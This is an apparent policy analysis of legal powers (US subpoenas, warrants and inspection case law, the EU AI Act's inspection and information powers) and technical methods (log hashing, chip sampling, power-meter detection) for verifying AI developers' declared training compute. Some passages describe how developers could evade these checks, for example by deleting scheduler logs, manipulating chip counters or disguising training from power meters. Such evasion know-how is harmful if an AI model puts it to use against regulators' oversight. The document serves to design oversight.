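The civil investigative demand is the main compulsory tool in civil cases, according to Practical Law's *DOJ and FTC Antitrust Investigations* (2023). Under the U.S. Code's *Civil investigative demands*, the Justice Department may send one to anyone it has "reason to believe" may have relevant material, including companies it doesn't suspect of wrongdoing. The demand must name the conduct under investigation and describe the required documents clearly enough for the recipient to identify them. Someone who knows how the company searched its files must then swear that it has handed over all of them.

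Under the U.S. Congress' *Antitrust Civil Process Act* (2019), a company that asks a court to narrow the demand still has to deliver the parts it doesn't contest. If a company refuses the demand, the department has to get a court order, and the company risks punishment only if it disobeys that order.

The FTC's procedure adds a meeting that would be useful in a compute audit. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Inquiries; Investigations; Compulsory Processes* (2023) requires the company to meet FTC staff within 14 days and, if electronic records are at issue, to bring someone who knows its data systems. An AI developer could send an engineer to explain which scheduler its cluster uses and how long it keeps the logs. If the company still objects, it can petition the commissioners, who rule within 40 days. Like the Justice Department, the FTC needs a court order before it can punish a company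 for refusing to comply with a subpoena.

The FTC also has a power that, on paper, resembles a dawn raid. Section 9 of the FTC Act (*Documentary evidence; depositions; witnesses* in the U.S. Code) gives it access "at all reasonable times" to the documentary evidence of a company under investigation, and the right to copy it. But FTC staff can't force their way in, so if a company refuses, they have to go to court. In 1924 the Supreme Court also stopped the FTC from using section 9 to search tobacco companies' correspondence in the hope of finding evidence of wrongdoing, which Justice Holmes called a fishing expedition.

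Section 6(b) is broader because the FTC can use it for studies with no specific law enforcement purpose. In January 2024 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to answer questions about their partnerships within 45 days. The companies were still supplying information that September, according to the FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). The report covered developers' discounted access to computing power but combined or anonymised confidential details. In September 2025 the FTC sent seven companies similar orders about AI companions, again with 45 days to reply (FTC, *Order to File a Special Report*, 2025).

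The 2024 study shows that one authority can question hosts and developers at the same time. With suitable questions, the authority could compare the chips a host says it supplied with the chips a developer says it used. The court order is a more serious threat to both than the daily penalty of $700, which is too small to matter to them. A company with annual revenue of $10 billion takes in that much about every two seconds.

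Merger reviews put more pressure on companies. If the FTC or the Justice Department makes a second request for information, the companies can't complete the merger until they have answered it and waited, usually another 30 days. If they go ahead anyway, they risk a penalty of up to $53,088 a day (eCFR, *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts*). The FTC (2025) describes the system as a powerful incentive to submit information, because the companies want to close the deal. A compute law could similarly bar a developer from releasing a model until it had answered questions about the training. This would have little effect on models already released or meant only for internal use.

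### Grand juries and search warrants

Price-fixing is a crime in the United States, with a maximum sentence of ten years. The Department of Justice (2018) explains that criminal antitrust investigations typically involve a grand jury, a group of citizens who investigate possible crimes and decide whether to bring charges. In practice, prosecutors choose which records to subpoena, but the company collects them itself. Prosecutors don't need strong evidence first, and a judge will normally uphold the subpoena if there is a reasonable possibility that the records are relevant.

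A search warrant is the closest American equivalent of a dawn raid. Agents, usually from the FBI, have to show a judge probable cause that they will find evidence of a crime at a particular place. This is a higher standard than the "sufficiently serious indicia" the European Commission needs. The agents then have up to 14 days to carry out the search, and can seize computers or copy their data.

Knowingly making a false statement to a federal agency is already a crime. If Congress required developers to declare their training compute to an agency, investigators could therefore get a warrant if they had good evidence that a developer had lied deliberately, but not if they only disagreed with the developer about whether an experiment counted toward the declared total.

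### What partly replaces surprise

A written demand tells a company what investigators want weeks before it has to answer. The company must stop deleting relevant records when it receives the demand, or earlier if it expects an investigation. Under FTC rules, this duty lapses if the staff send nothing in writing for 12 months, even if they haven't told the company that the investigation is over. Under a similar rule, a compute authority with a slow investigation would need to send reminders, or a developer could lawfully clear its scheduler logs.

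Criminal penalties help enforce the duty to preserve records. *Senate Report 1090* (1961) proposed making it a crime to destroy, hide or falsify documents covered by a civil investigative demand. Congress adopted the proposal in 1962, and the maximum sentence is now five years. Since 2002, a separate law has allowed up to 20 years in prison for falsifying or destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation, even one that has not yet begun.

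These penalties may deter deletion better than European fines do. In the earlier cartel example, the company could expect to save €150 million by deleting a folder, but the employee who had to delete it would save nothing and, in the United States, could go to prison. However, US prosecutors have to prove intent, whereas the European Commission can fine a company for a carelessly broken seal.

Leniency also gives the authorities evidence they might otherwise need a raid to find. Under the Justice Department's policy, the first cartel member to confess and cooperate can avoid criminal charges for itself and its cooperating staff, which gives each member a reason to confess before the others do.

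This would work poorly for compute declarations, because a developer can understate its total without help from another company. Its host may not know what the developer declared. Rewards for employees would be more useful. In July 2025 the Antitrust Division began offering whistleblowers up to 30% of the criminal fines that result from their information. A compute law could offer engineers similar rewards.

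### When an inspection needs a warrant

Until 1967, American officials could carry out many routine inspections without a warrant. That year, in See v. Seattle, the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of Norman See, who had refused to let a fire inspector into his locked warehouse during a routine citywide check. The Court held, by six votes to three, that officials need a warrant to enter the private parts of business premises without consent. An agency may demand records without a warrant, but the business must be able to challenge the demand in court before it is penalized.

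The Court made these warrants fairly easy to get in Camara v. Municipal Court, a case about home inspections decided the same day. Officials don't need evidence about a particular building if they choose it under reasonable standards, which can be based on factors such as the age of the buildings in an area.

Marshall v. Barlow's (1978) applied the rule to workplace safety inspections. A federal inspector asked to inspect the working areas of an electrical and plumbing business in Idaho. Nobody had complained about the business, and the agency had picked it through its selection process. The owner refused, and the Supreme Court held by five votes to three that the inspector needed a warrant. It added that a judge could grant one if the agency had chosen the business under a general plan based on neutral criteria.

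US law therefore allows officials to inspect premises at random, as well as to demand records without suspicion, as the IRS can.

There is an exception for "closely regulated" industries. In New York v. Burger (1987), police officers entered a Brooklyn junkyard and asked for its licence and its register of vehicles. The owner had neither. The officers checked the serial numbers of the cars and found that some were stolen. The Supreme Court upheld the search without a warrant by six votes to three, reasoning that people who enter a heavily regulated trade can expect less privacy. It set three conditions for inspections of this kind:

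- the government has a substantial interest in regulating the industry
- inspections without a warrant are necessary for the regulation to work
- the law makes inspections regular and predictable enough, and limits officials' discretion enough, to replace a warrant.

Lower courts applied the exception to many other trades until the Supreme Court read it more narrowly in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015). Los Angeles required hotels to show their guest registers to any police officer on demand, and an operator who refused could go to jail for six months. By five votes to four, the Court struck down the rule because hotels could not have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before facing a penalty.

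The city argued that hotels were closely regulated. The majority replied that the Court had recognised only four such industries in 45 years: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and junkyards. Hotels need licences and must meet hygiene standards, but the majority, citing a brief from Google, thought that if such general rules were enough, almost any business would qualify. Little, in *An “opportunity for precompliance review” is constitutionally required for most government inspection*, also read the judgment as restricting the exception for closely regulated industries.

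Los Angeles also argued that hotels would falsify their registers if they had time to object. The Court rejected this argument because the police could get a warrant without telling the hotel, or guard the register until a judge heard the objection.

### Whether frontier AI development is closely regulated

If the exception covered the training of the most capable AI models, Congress could let inspectors into a cluster without a warrant. The best argument for covering it is the danger it poses. In Patel, a case about hotels, the Court asked whether something inherent in the business posed "a clear and significant risk to the public welfare". The heads of several leading AI developers have called for a slower pace of development because of the risks of their own technology.

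The AI industry's youth need not rule out the exception for closely regulated industries. In Donovan v. Dewey (1981), which concerned mines, the Supreme Court said it would be absurd if a new industry as dangerous as nuclear power could never qualify just because its regulation was recent. Courts have kept using the exception since Patel. In 2016 a federal appeals court upheld a rule requiring truck drivers to install electronic devices that log their driving hours, partly because trucking was closely regulated and drivers had often falsified their paper logs. A scheduler log is a comparable record, and a developer could have a similar reason to falsify it.

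The first argument against inspecting AI developers without a warrant is that they are less regulated than the businesses in Dewey and Burger, whose owners knew their industry was subject to detailed rules and routine inspections. A US developer needs no licence to train a model, and state AI laws mostly require it to publish safety plans and report incidents. Banks accept examiners without a warrant, but they need a charter to operate, and national banks have had federal examiners since the 1860s.

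It is also unclear which companies the industry would include. The same cluster may be used to train a large language model one month and forecast the weather the next. If renting out many chips were enough to qualify a company, the exception could cover most of cloud computing, but the Patel majority wanted to keep it narrow.

Even if a court accepted that frontier AI was closely regulated, the government would have to show why it couldn't get a warrant. Los Angeles had about 2,000 hotels, and the Court still thought that the police could get warrants when they needed them. Perhaps a few dozen companies train models near the legal thresholds, so applying for warrants would take little paperwork. A warrant obtained in secret preserves surprise as well as an inspection without one, which would weaken any government argument that it must skip the warrant because someone can edit a log in seconds.

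For now, a court would probably reject a law that relied on the exception. A federal licensing system with regular inspections would have a better chance of being upheld, especially after a serious accident. Congress doesn't need to take that risk, because the same cases describe two kinds of inspection that don't depend on the exception.

### A warrant based on neutral selection

Congress could let an authority apply for an administrative warrant under a published selection plan, as the Supreme Court suggested in Barlow's. Suppose 12 developers each declare a total between 5 × 10^25 and 10^26 operations, just under the threshold used in California and New York, and the authority draws three by lot each year. Each developer would have a 25% chance of inspection in any one year and a 58% chance of at least one inspection in three years.

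The authority would apply to a judge with the plan, the result of the draw, and a list of the sites, records and dates it wanted to check. It would not need evidence that the developer had done anything wrong. The developer would not be told about the application, so inspectors could still arrive unannounced.

If the authority had a tip about a particular developer, it could base its application for an administrative warrant on that evidence instead. The evidence would not have to be as strong as in a criminal case.

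### A demand that the developer can contest first

Congress could let officials issue administrative subpoenas themselves for records that already exist. Such powers are common, and the Justice Department counted about 335 of them in federal law in 2002. A developer that objected could challenge the subpoena before a court or an administrative law judge, and would face no penalty until the judge ruled.

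The weak point is the time between the demand and the ruling, when records could be altered. In Patel, the Court allowed officers to guard a hotel's register until the ruling if they reasonably suspected that the hotel would alter it. To protect a scheduler log, officials could have the developer turn off automatic deletion and give them the log's hash on the first day. The developer would find it hard to object on privacy grounds, since a hash reveals nothing about the log's contents.

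The FTC gives a company 20 days to object and its commissioners another 40 to decide, and it must still go to court if the company refuses to comply. A compute law should set a shorter timetable. It could send objections directly to an administrative law judge and set a deadline of a week or two.

Developers would be less able to block demands for records that belong to their hosts. In United States v. Miller (1976), the Supreme Court held that a bank customer could not use the Fourth Amendment to block a demand for the bank's own records. By the same reasoning, a developer probably couldn't block a demand for its host's invoices and power readings, though the host could contest it.

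Regular reports on every customer would be harder to defend. In 2019 a federal judge in New York blocked a city law that would have required Airbnb and a competitor to hand over monthly data about people renting out homes on their sites. The judge objected to the scale of the demand, which covered everyone regardless of suspicion. A law that required compute providers to report only their largest customers would be easier to justify.

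## Inspection powers in AI law

EU officials can now enter an AI company's offices without warning, but only to check its AI products, not to measure how much computing power it used to train a model. To find that out, the European Commission has to demand records or technical access from the developer. The main state AI laws in the United States give officials no right of entry.

### The AI Office's power to inspect

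The AI Office's inspection power comes from Article 75a of the EU AI Act, which the European Parliament and Council added in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*. The AI Office is legally the same body as the Commission. Much of the article's wording closely follows Article 20 of Regulation 1/2003, the basis for dawn raids in EU competition law.

| | Dawn raid (Article 20) | AI inspection (Article 75a) |
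|---|---|---|
| Grounds | Evidence that justifies a suspicion | The inspection must be necessary for supervision |
| What officials tell the company | Subject, purpose, starting date, penalties, right to go to court | Subject, purpose, fines, right to go to court |
| Entry | The company's premises, land and vehicles | The company's business premises, land or property in the EU |
| Records | Examine and copy business records in any medium | Examine and copy relevant books, data and other material in any medium |
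| Questions | Ask staff to explain facts or documents, and record the answers | Almost identical |
| Seals | For as long as the inspection requires | The same |
| Private homes | Under Article 21, with a judge's approval | No equivalent power |
| Remote inspection | No express power | Yes |
| If the company resists | National authorities help, with police if necessary | The same |
| Maximum fine for refusing | 1% of annual turnover | 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is higher |

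Article 75a allows surprise inspections, although it doesn't contain the word "unannounced". It refers to Article 14(4)(d) of Regulation 2019/1020, the EU's general law on product checks, which lets authorities carry out "unannounced on-site inspections". The AI Office has to tell the national authority before it inspects, but it only has to inform the company when it conducts the inspection. However, the AI Office must notify a company when it opens a formal investigation, so it would need to make a surprise visit before then, which Article 75a allows.

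The AI Office needs "reasonable grounds to suspect" a breach to open a formal investigation, but Article 75a sets no such condition for an inspection. As written, this makes an AI inspection more like a bank examination than a dawn raid, and the AI Office could perhaps choose companies at random. Doing so would be legally risky, though, because EU law protects companies against arbitrary intervention by any authority, and Article 75a contains no selection criteria of the kind that the Strasbourg court called on Italy to adopt in Italgomme.

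If national law requires a judge's permission, the AI Office must apply for it, and may also apply as a precaution. The judge has almost the same limited role as in a competition case under Roquette Frères, and can't decide whether the inspection is necessary. Lawmakers adopted Article 75a on 8 July 2026, eight days before the Court of Justice ruled on phones used for both work and private life. The article has no separate approval procedure for those phones, so the AI Office would have to arrange one under national law.

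AI law includes two powers that are missing from the competition law it copied. The AI Office can inspect remotely, and it can order a company to keep any data and documents needed to check compliance. The Commission has only consulted on adding these powers to Regulation 1/2003.

In the earlier cartel example, deleting a folder saved the company more than the maximum obstruction fine of €100 million. If the deletion breached an AI Office order, the maximum would be €300 million, which might exceed the savings. The AI Office can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover and recover its supervision costs from a company that broke the rules.

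### Why these powers don't cover training compute

European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, explains that the Act regulates AI systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities. ChatGPT, for example, is a system, and the GPT model that produces its answers is a general-purpose model. The 10^25 FLOP threshold applies to the model.

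Article 75a applies only to the systems listed in Article 75(1). These are:

- systems built on a general-purpose model by the company that developed the model, or by another company in its group, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement and critical infrastructure
- systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine, or that are one themselves.

The list covers products from most of the large developers, so the AI Office can visit the right companies. However, it has to visit them to check a system.

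The Act's text doesn't support extending an inspection of an AI system to how the developer trained the model on the ground that the model is part of the system. Article 75a gives the AI Office powers for its tasks under Article 75(1), which concern obligations "in relation to" AI systems, whereas the duty to notify the Commission that a model has crossed the threshold concerns the model. Article 75a is also in the part of the Act on systems, while the Commission's powers over models are in a later part, Articles 88 to 94. The European Parliament and Council left those articles unchanged when they wrote the new inspection powers, and a recital says that the AI Office may not get around the limits on one power by relying on a related one.

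One narrow exception concerns high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Their developers must document the computational resources used to develop and train them. This duty begins on 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses. If a developer built recruitment software on its own model, the AI Office could inspect the company to check that documentation. The developer might reply that the figure covers only the work of adapting the model for recruitment, not the original training run.

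Inspectors might also come across evidence about compute while checking something else. Article 75a lets the AI Office use what it finds "only for the purpose of this Regulation". The rules on models are in the same regulation, so the Commission could probably use an email about an undeclared training run that it found by chance while investigating a chatbot. But under the Deutsche Bahn judgment, it couldn't use the chatbot investigation as a pretext to search for such evidence.

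### Whose premises, and where

Article 75a lets officials enter the premises of "the operator concerned". According to the definitions reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75a*, an operator is a provider, product manufacturer, deployer, authorised representative, importer or distributor. A company that only rents out computing power is none of these, so the AI Office has no clear right to enter its data centre. Regulation 2019/1020 is broader, because it covers any premises a company uses for its business, which could include rented space. But the recital against getting around limits suggests the AI Office can't rely on that wording.

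The premises must also be in the EU, so inspectors could enter a developer's Dublin office but not its cluster in Texas. Article 75a doesn't say that the data they examine must be in the EU, so a remote inspection might reach records in Texas. The Nuctech case should clarify how far an EU authority can go in demanding data from abroad.

### Requests for information about models

For general-purpose models, the Commission relies mainly on Article 91, which lets it ask a developer for the technical documentation the Act requires, or for any other information it needs to assess compliance. The documentation must include the training time and the computational resources used, for example as a number of floating-point operations. The Commission could also ask for the evidence behind those figures, such as the scheduler log or the measurements used to calculate utilisation.

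Article 91 covers every developer of a general-purpose model, including those that say they are below 10^25 FLOP. This matters because a developer that has understated its total will not have notified the Commission. However, a developer that releases a model under a free and open-source licence doesn't have to prepare the technical documentation unless the model carries systemic risk. The Commission might therefore have to ask an exempt developer for a calculation it has never written down.

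Under Article 91, the developer searches its own files, as with any request for information. The Commission can send the request only to the developer, not to the host, so it can't get a second set of records from an independent company. Article 91 also doesn't let the Commission order a developer to preserve its logs. The AI Office has that power when it supervises a chatbot, but not when it checks the compute used to train the chatbot's model.

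A developer that ignores a request, or answers it falsely or incompletely, risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Stan notes that the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the EU market, which could be a greater threat than a fine to a developer that earns much of its income there.

### Technical access to a model

Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate a model to assess compliance if the answers to its requests are not enough, or to investigate systemic risks. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* sets out the access the Commission may demand. Most of the items on this long list would reveal little about past training compute.

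| Access | What it could reveal about past compute |
|---|---|
| Programming interface for sending the model questions | Almost nothing |
| Source code | Settings and number format, if it includes the training code; not how often or how long the developer ran it |
| Model weights | The number of parameters (P) |
| Infrastructure that hosts the model | The chips that run the model now |
| Inspecting and changing the system's state during use | Almost nothing |
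| The same access as the developer's employees | Possibly scheduler and training logs |

The weights are the most useful item that the regulation names. If they show that a model uses 200 billion parameters for each token, then by the formula 6 × P × D, its main training run would reach 10^25 FLOP at about 8.3 trillion tokens. The Commission would then know what token count to look for, but the weights don't record how many tokens the developer processed. They also don't record synthetic data or discarded output, which the developer may have to count.

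The phrase "infrastructure used for hosting" refers to the machines on which the model is available now. A developer may have trained the model on a different cluster. Even if it used the same one, the chips would hold no trace of a run that finished months earlier.

Access equivalent to an employee's could be much more useful, since some engineers can open the scheduler log. The Commission could argue that it needs the log to check whether the developer counted its compute correctly. The developer could answer that Article 92 gives access to a model, and a scheduler log is a record about the model rather than part of it. The developer would have a good case, because an implementing regulation can't give the Commission more power than the Act does. The Commission could avoid the dispute by requesting the log under Article 91.

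The rules suit model testing better than compute audits. For example, the Commission can make a developer switch off any logging that would track the Commission's access. This makes sense when officials test a model, because the developer could otherwise study their questions. But in a compute audit, both sides would benefit from a record of which entries officials opened.

The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation. When it assesses their independence, it considers any contracts they have had with developers over at least the previous 12 months. The developer can object if it doubts their independence. The experts must also protect the developer's secrets. An expert in computing clusters could be very useful, but would still see only what the developer was required to provide.

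The Commission must announce all of this access in advance, in a decision that states what access it wants and by when. It may hold talks with the developer before adopting the decision. In urgent cases it can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, but only if there is a risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the Act. A doubtful compute figure would probably not meet these conditions.

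The Commission can sometimes bring a model under the stricter rules without an inspection or an exact compute figure, by using other evidence such as estimated training cost. Proving that the developer made a false declaration would be harder.

### How the Commission has used its powers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model developers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers in the EU, reports that developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Neither account mentions questions about training compute.

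Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November for more information about recent safety incidents. It wanted to know how many there had been, how they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. The newsletter also describes an open letter to EU leaders from three civil society groups, with support from two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. The groups pointed out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify what they declare, including about compute.

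The AI Office does not appear to have announced any inspection under Article 75a by early December. It has opened a channel for whistleblowers, whose reports could eventually provide grounds for an inspection.

### The October 2026 draft

On 12 October the Commission published draft rules for handling cases against companies under Article 75a and the following articles. The draft covers access to the evidence, business secrets and time limits for fines (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). It does not set out how officials should conduct an inspection. The AI Office therefore still has no equivalent of the explanatory note that tells companies what to expect in a dawn raid.

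Under the draft, only a company's outside advisers could see the full file, and the Commission would have five years to fine the company. Each of six investigative steps would restart this period, up to a limit of ten years. The rules for model developers, which the European Commission adopted in July, have similar time limits. Computing records do not last as long. A scheduler may delete its entries after a few months, which could leave the Commission without the log it needs to prove a case, even though it would still have years to fine the developer.

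Feedback on the draft closed on 9 November. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), published ten days later, broadly supported the draft but asked for better protection for third parties that give the Commission information. These third parties could include hosts and chip sellers, who may not want a large customer to know that they helped.

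The Commission planned to adopt the October draft of the rules by the end of 2026, but it does not appear to have done so by early December. The equivalent rules for models took just over four months to go from draft to adoption. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026) reported on that earlier draft in March, when the Commission planned to adopt it by the end of June. The Commission adopted it on 20 July. At the same pace, the October draft would become law in February 2027. The AI Office can inspect in the meantime because its powers come from the Act.

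### State laws and voluntary audits in the United States

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The state attorney general can sue a developer that breaks these rules and can demand records in an investigation, but the law does not authorize on-site inspections. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties and also relies on reports and penalties rather than inspections.

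Neither law appears to require developers to file their compute totals with the state. Officials would therefore have no declaration to check, and they may never learn of a developer that wrongly calculates its total as below 10^26 operations.

Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes this requirement in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) as the first of its kind in a state law. Auditors may visit a developer and examine its records, but that does not give state officials a right of entry. If an audit duty depends on a compute threshold, a developer could also avoid the audit by understating its compute.

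Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have promised to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported. The promise is part of a voluntary White House accord that the companies signed in September. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. If those standards covered compute records, the auditors could compare a company's declaration with its scheduler log. Their access would still depend on a contract with the company, however, and the accord gives government officials no right to enter.

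## Which powers would help confirm training compute

Of the powers borrowed from competition, banking and tax law, copying a cluster's complete scheduler log and comparing it with records the developer doesn't control would help most to confirm training compute. Entering the data centre would mainly help inspectors count chips, and they could ask engineers what a job was for. None of these powers would reliably uncover a cluster the developer never declared.

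Most research on verifying AI compute deals with a harder problem, in which one government checks another. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) distinguishes companies avoiding a reporting duty, which would mostly alter software, from states, which could take chips apart in a laboratory or tamper with them at the factory. The paper also rates 20 methods by readiness. Authorities could already use physical inspections and cloud providers' billing records, but tamper-resistant operation counters on chips and cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model still need research. An authority that only has to check companies can start with the methods that already exist.

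| Power | Evidence it reaches | Wrong claims it could catch | What surprise adds | What it could expose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entering and counting chips | Number and type of chips; jobs running that day | Wrong chip type; chips missing from the inventory | Little for the count, a lot for the running jobs | Site layout and security |
| Copying logs | Chips and hours for every job | Omitted runs; arithmetic mistakes | A lot, unless someone else holds a copy | Research plans; other customers' jobs |
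| Direct read-only access | Measured utilisation; details of odd jobs | Mistakes; some disputes about what counts | Little | Code and weights, if the account is too broad |
| Questioning engineers | Purpose of jobs; what staff believed | Disputes about what counts; omitted runs; sometimes undeclared sites | A lot, for the first answers | Unreleased research |
| Seals | None, but they protect logs overnight | None directly | Seals are of little use without it | Almost nothing |
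| Inspecting the host | Chip-hours billed; power use | Omitted runs on rented chips | Little for bills, more for short-lived logs | Other customers' data |
| Resident examiner | All of the above, over time | Mistakes; omitted runs; late changes to a calculation | Nothing, since the examiner is already there | The most, because access continues |

### Counting chips

An inspector with an inventory can check serial numbers and confirm how many chips of each type the site holds. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think governments with access to the data centres could immediately start sending inspectors to count the chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed. They argue more generally that physical access can often substitute for technology that isn't ready.

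The chip count gives the most the site could have computed, but not what the chips did. Shavit designed the weight snapshots to provide evidence of that. An inspector would first check a chip's serial number, which also shows that the owner hasn't secretly sold it. The inspector would then read the hashes of the chip's snapshots and look for signs of tampering. An owner who didn't want inspectors in the building could send the servers to a neutral site.

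Inspectors would need to examine only a sample of chips. If an owner with 100,000 H100s carried out a prohibited 30-day run of about 10^25 FLOP, the run would occupy around 3,800 of those chips at full speed, on Shavit's assumptions. By picking 63 chips at random each month, or about 770 a year, inspectors would have about a 90% chance of finding at least one that had taken part and saved a snapshot. For a run of 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, about 60 chips a year would be enough, because a larger run uses more of the owner's chips.

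But for now, inspectors can use a sample of chips to confirm an inventory, not a training run. Confirming a training run would require new firmware on the chips and a reliable way to test whether the training the developer described produced the snapshot. Shavit left that test as an open problem in 2023, and Ansari still rated it as needing research in April 2026.

### Copying logs and reading the system

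*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a check called compute accounting, which Scher and Thiergart also recommend. A data centre operator lists what its chips did, the verifier tests the list, and the operator must show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a prohibited run. This is much like the search for missing chip-hours in a scheduler log.

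The log is weak evidence because the developer's own system wrote it. An inspector can test an entry by rerunning a small piece of the training, as in Shavit's design. The inspector starts from one set of saved weights, repeats the next steps with the developer's data and settings, and checks whether the result is close to the next saved set. A match supports the declared number of parameters and tokens for that stretch, and the test uses a tiny fraction of the full run's compute.

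However, small variations in the hardware prevent an exact match, and Shavit notes that researchers have found ways to fake results that pass early versions of this test. The test also requires the developer's weights and training data, so it would have to run on machines that both sides trust.

Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a way to keep such material on site. Devices attached to the network cables would send the verifier only hashes of the data passing in and out of the servers. The verifier could later pick some hashes at random, and the developer would have to feed the matching data into an isolated computing environment. Only an answer in an agreed format could leave that environment.

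*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a related method that produces raw evidence of what a cluster ran. Someone still has to check that evidence against the rules. Sending the authority a daily hash of the scheduler log would be a much simpler version of the same idea and would need no new devices.

Direct read-only access is most useful for checking utilisation. According to Ansari, the H100 already has counters that track its operations. An inspector could compare their readings with the developer's figure while a job is running and quickly find an honest mistake. But chip makers intended these counters for debugging, and a dishonest owner might be able to manipulate them. The inspector's account should give access only to the scheduler and the monitoring tools, since an ordinary engineer's account might also expose code and weights.

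### Questioning engineers and sealing records

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to verify an agreement. Three are technical: security features in chips, devices that record network traffic, and sensors such as power meters. The others rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the technical methods until much more research is done, but that whistleblower programmes and interviews could offer some assurance at short notice.

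Interviews and whistleblower programmes work partly because many people know about a large training run. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. That many people would find it hard to keep to the same false story. But a developer could limit knowledge of an undeclared run to a few trusted staff, and automation may shrink the teams.

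Interviews are particularly useful for disputes about what counts toward the total. If inspectors separately ask two engineers what a job was for, and one calls it a failed experiment while the other calls it a stage of the final model, the inspectors know which records to open next. Surprise helps because the engineers have had no time to agree on an answer. Inspectors can also ask where else the developer runs jobs, which might lead them to an undeclared site. Baker and colleagues suggest protecting trade secrets by limiting questions to a narrow scope that both sides have agreed on.

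A seal can physically protect a log server overnight, but it doesn't show how much compute was used for training or stop an administrator from deleting the log remotely. Cankaya doubts that seals alone could stop a highly capable state and would add continuous physical monitoring. Guards are probably unnecessary for a company that risks a large fine if a seal is broken.

### Inspecting the host and measuring power

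A host's billing records would usually show a long run on rented chips that a developer had failed to report. A surprise inspection adds little here, since the host has already sent the bills. Software can also use a host's measurements of power, network traffic and chip activity to estimate whether a job was training. Ansari reports 95% accuracy in tests on ten types of model, but nobody had systematically tested the software against deliberate disguise.

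A power meter outside the developer's control may be harder to fool. Power use during most large training runs follows a regular rhythm that repeats about once a second. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a meter for the whole facility could detect this rhythm. They simulated a data centre whose operator claimed to be answering users' queries but was training a model. When the operator did not try to hide the training, their method detected it in at least 96% of five-minute recordings, with false alarms in 1%.

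Most of the simulated disguises failed. Those that often worked for five minutes at a time were much less successful over a whole day, and in small-scale experiments they needed roughly two to four times as much compute to reach the same result.

The meter has to take at least two readings a second. Electricity suppliers often record one total every 15 or 30 minutes, so an authority would probably have to install its own meter. The method has not yet been tried on a real data centre. Bulk processing of queries can produce a similar cycle, and Kimpson and colleagues say that total energy use gives only a weak limit on the amount of computation. Inspectors could therefore use the readings to challenge a log that lists the chips as idle or serving customers, but not to calculate the missing FLOP figure.

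### A resident examiner

For 13 years from 1988, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari use this as one model of treaty inspection in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* Each team watched one factory for one banned type of missile. A resident compute examiner would have a harder job, because the same chips can do both permitted and undeclared work.

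In a study from Uppsala University, Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties signed between 1959 and 2015. International inspection bodies used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other directly. They recommend the same approach for AI, with continuous monitoring as the main method and on-site inspections when something looks wrong. For compute, that would mean daily log hashes and a power meter, with examiners visiting when the totals didn't match.

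The study also found that states tend not to demand a special inspection when the suspected violator has a powerful ally. A regulator might likewise hesitate to inspect a developer that its government considered nationally important. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose automatic triggers for inspections, so that nobody has to make an accusation. A compute law could require an inspection whenever unexplained chip-hours exceeded a fixed amount.

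*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. At higher levels, the auditor relies less on what the company says.

| Assurance level | Duration | Access relevant to compute | Undisclosed training runs | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Staff statements about training | Not detected | Available |
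| 2, moderate | Months | Compute allocation records; samples of training logs | Not detected | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3, high | Several years | Detailed logs and compute accounting | Major runs detected | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; hardware checks; short-notice inspections | Even fairly small runs detected | Possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues assumed significant investment soon when they set dates for levels 3 and 4. They estimated that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit $1 million or more. The higher levels could cost several million dollars a year. Brundage and colleagues recommended level 2 as the near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Audits at that level would not detect training runs that a developer omitted.

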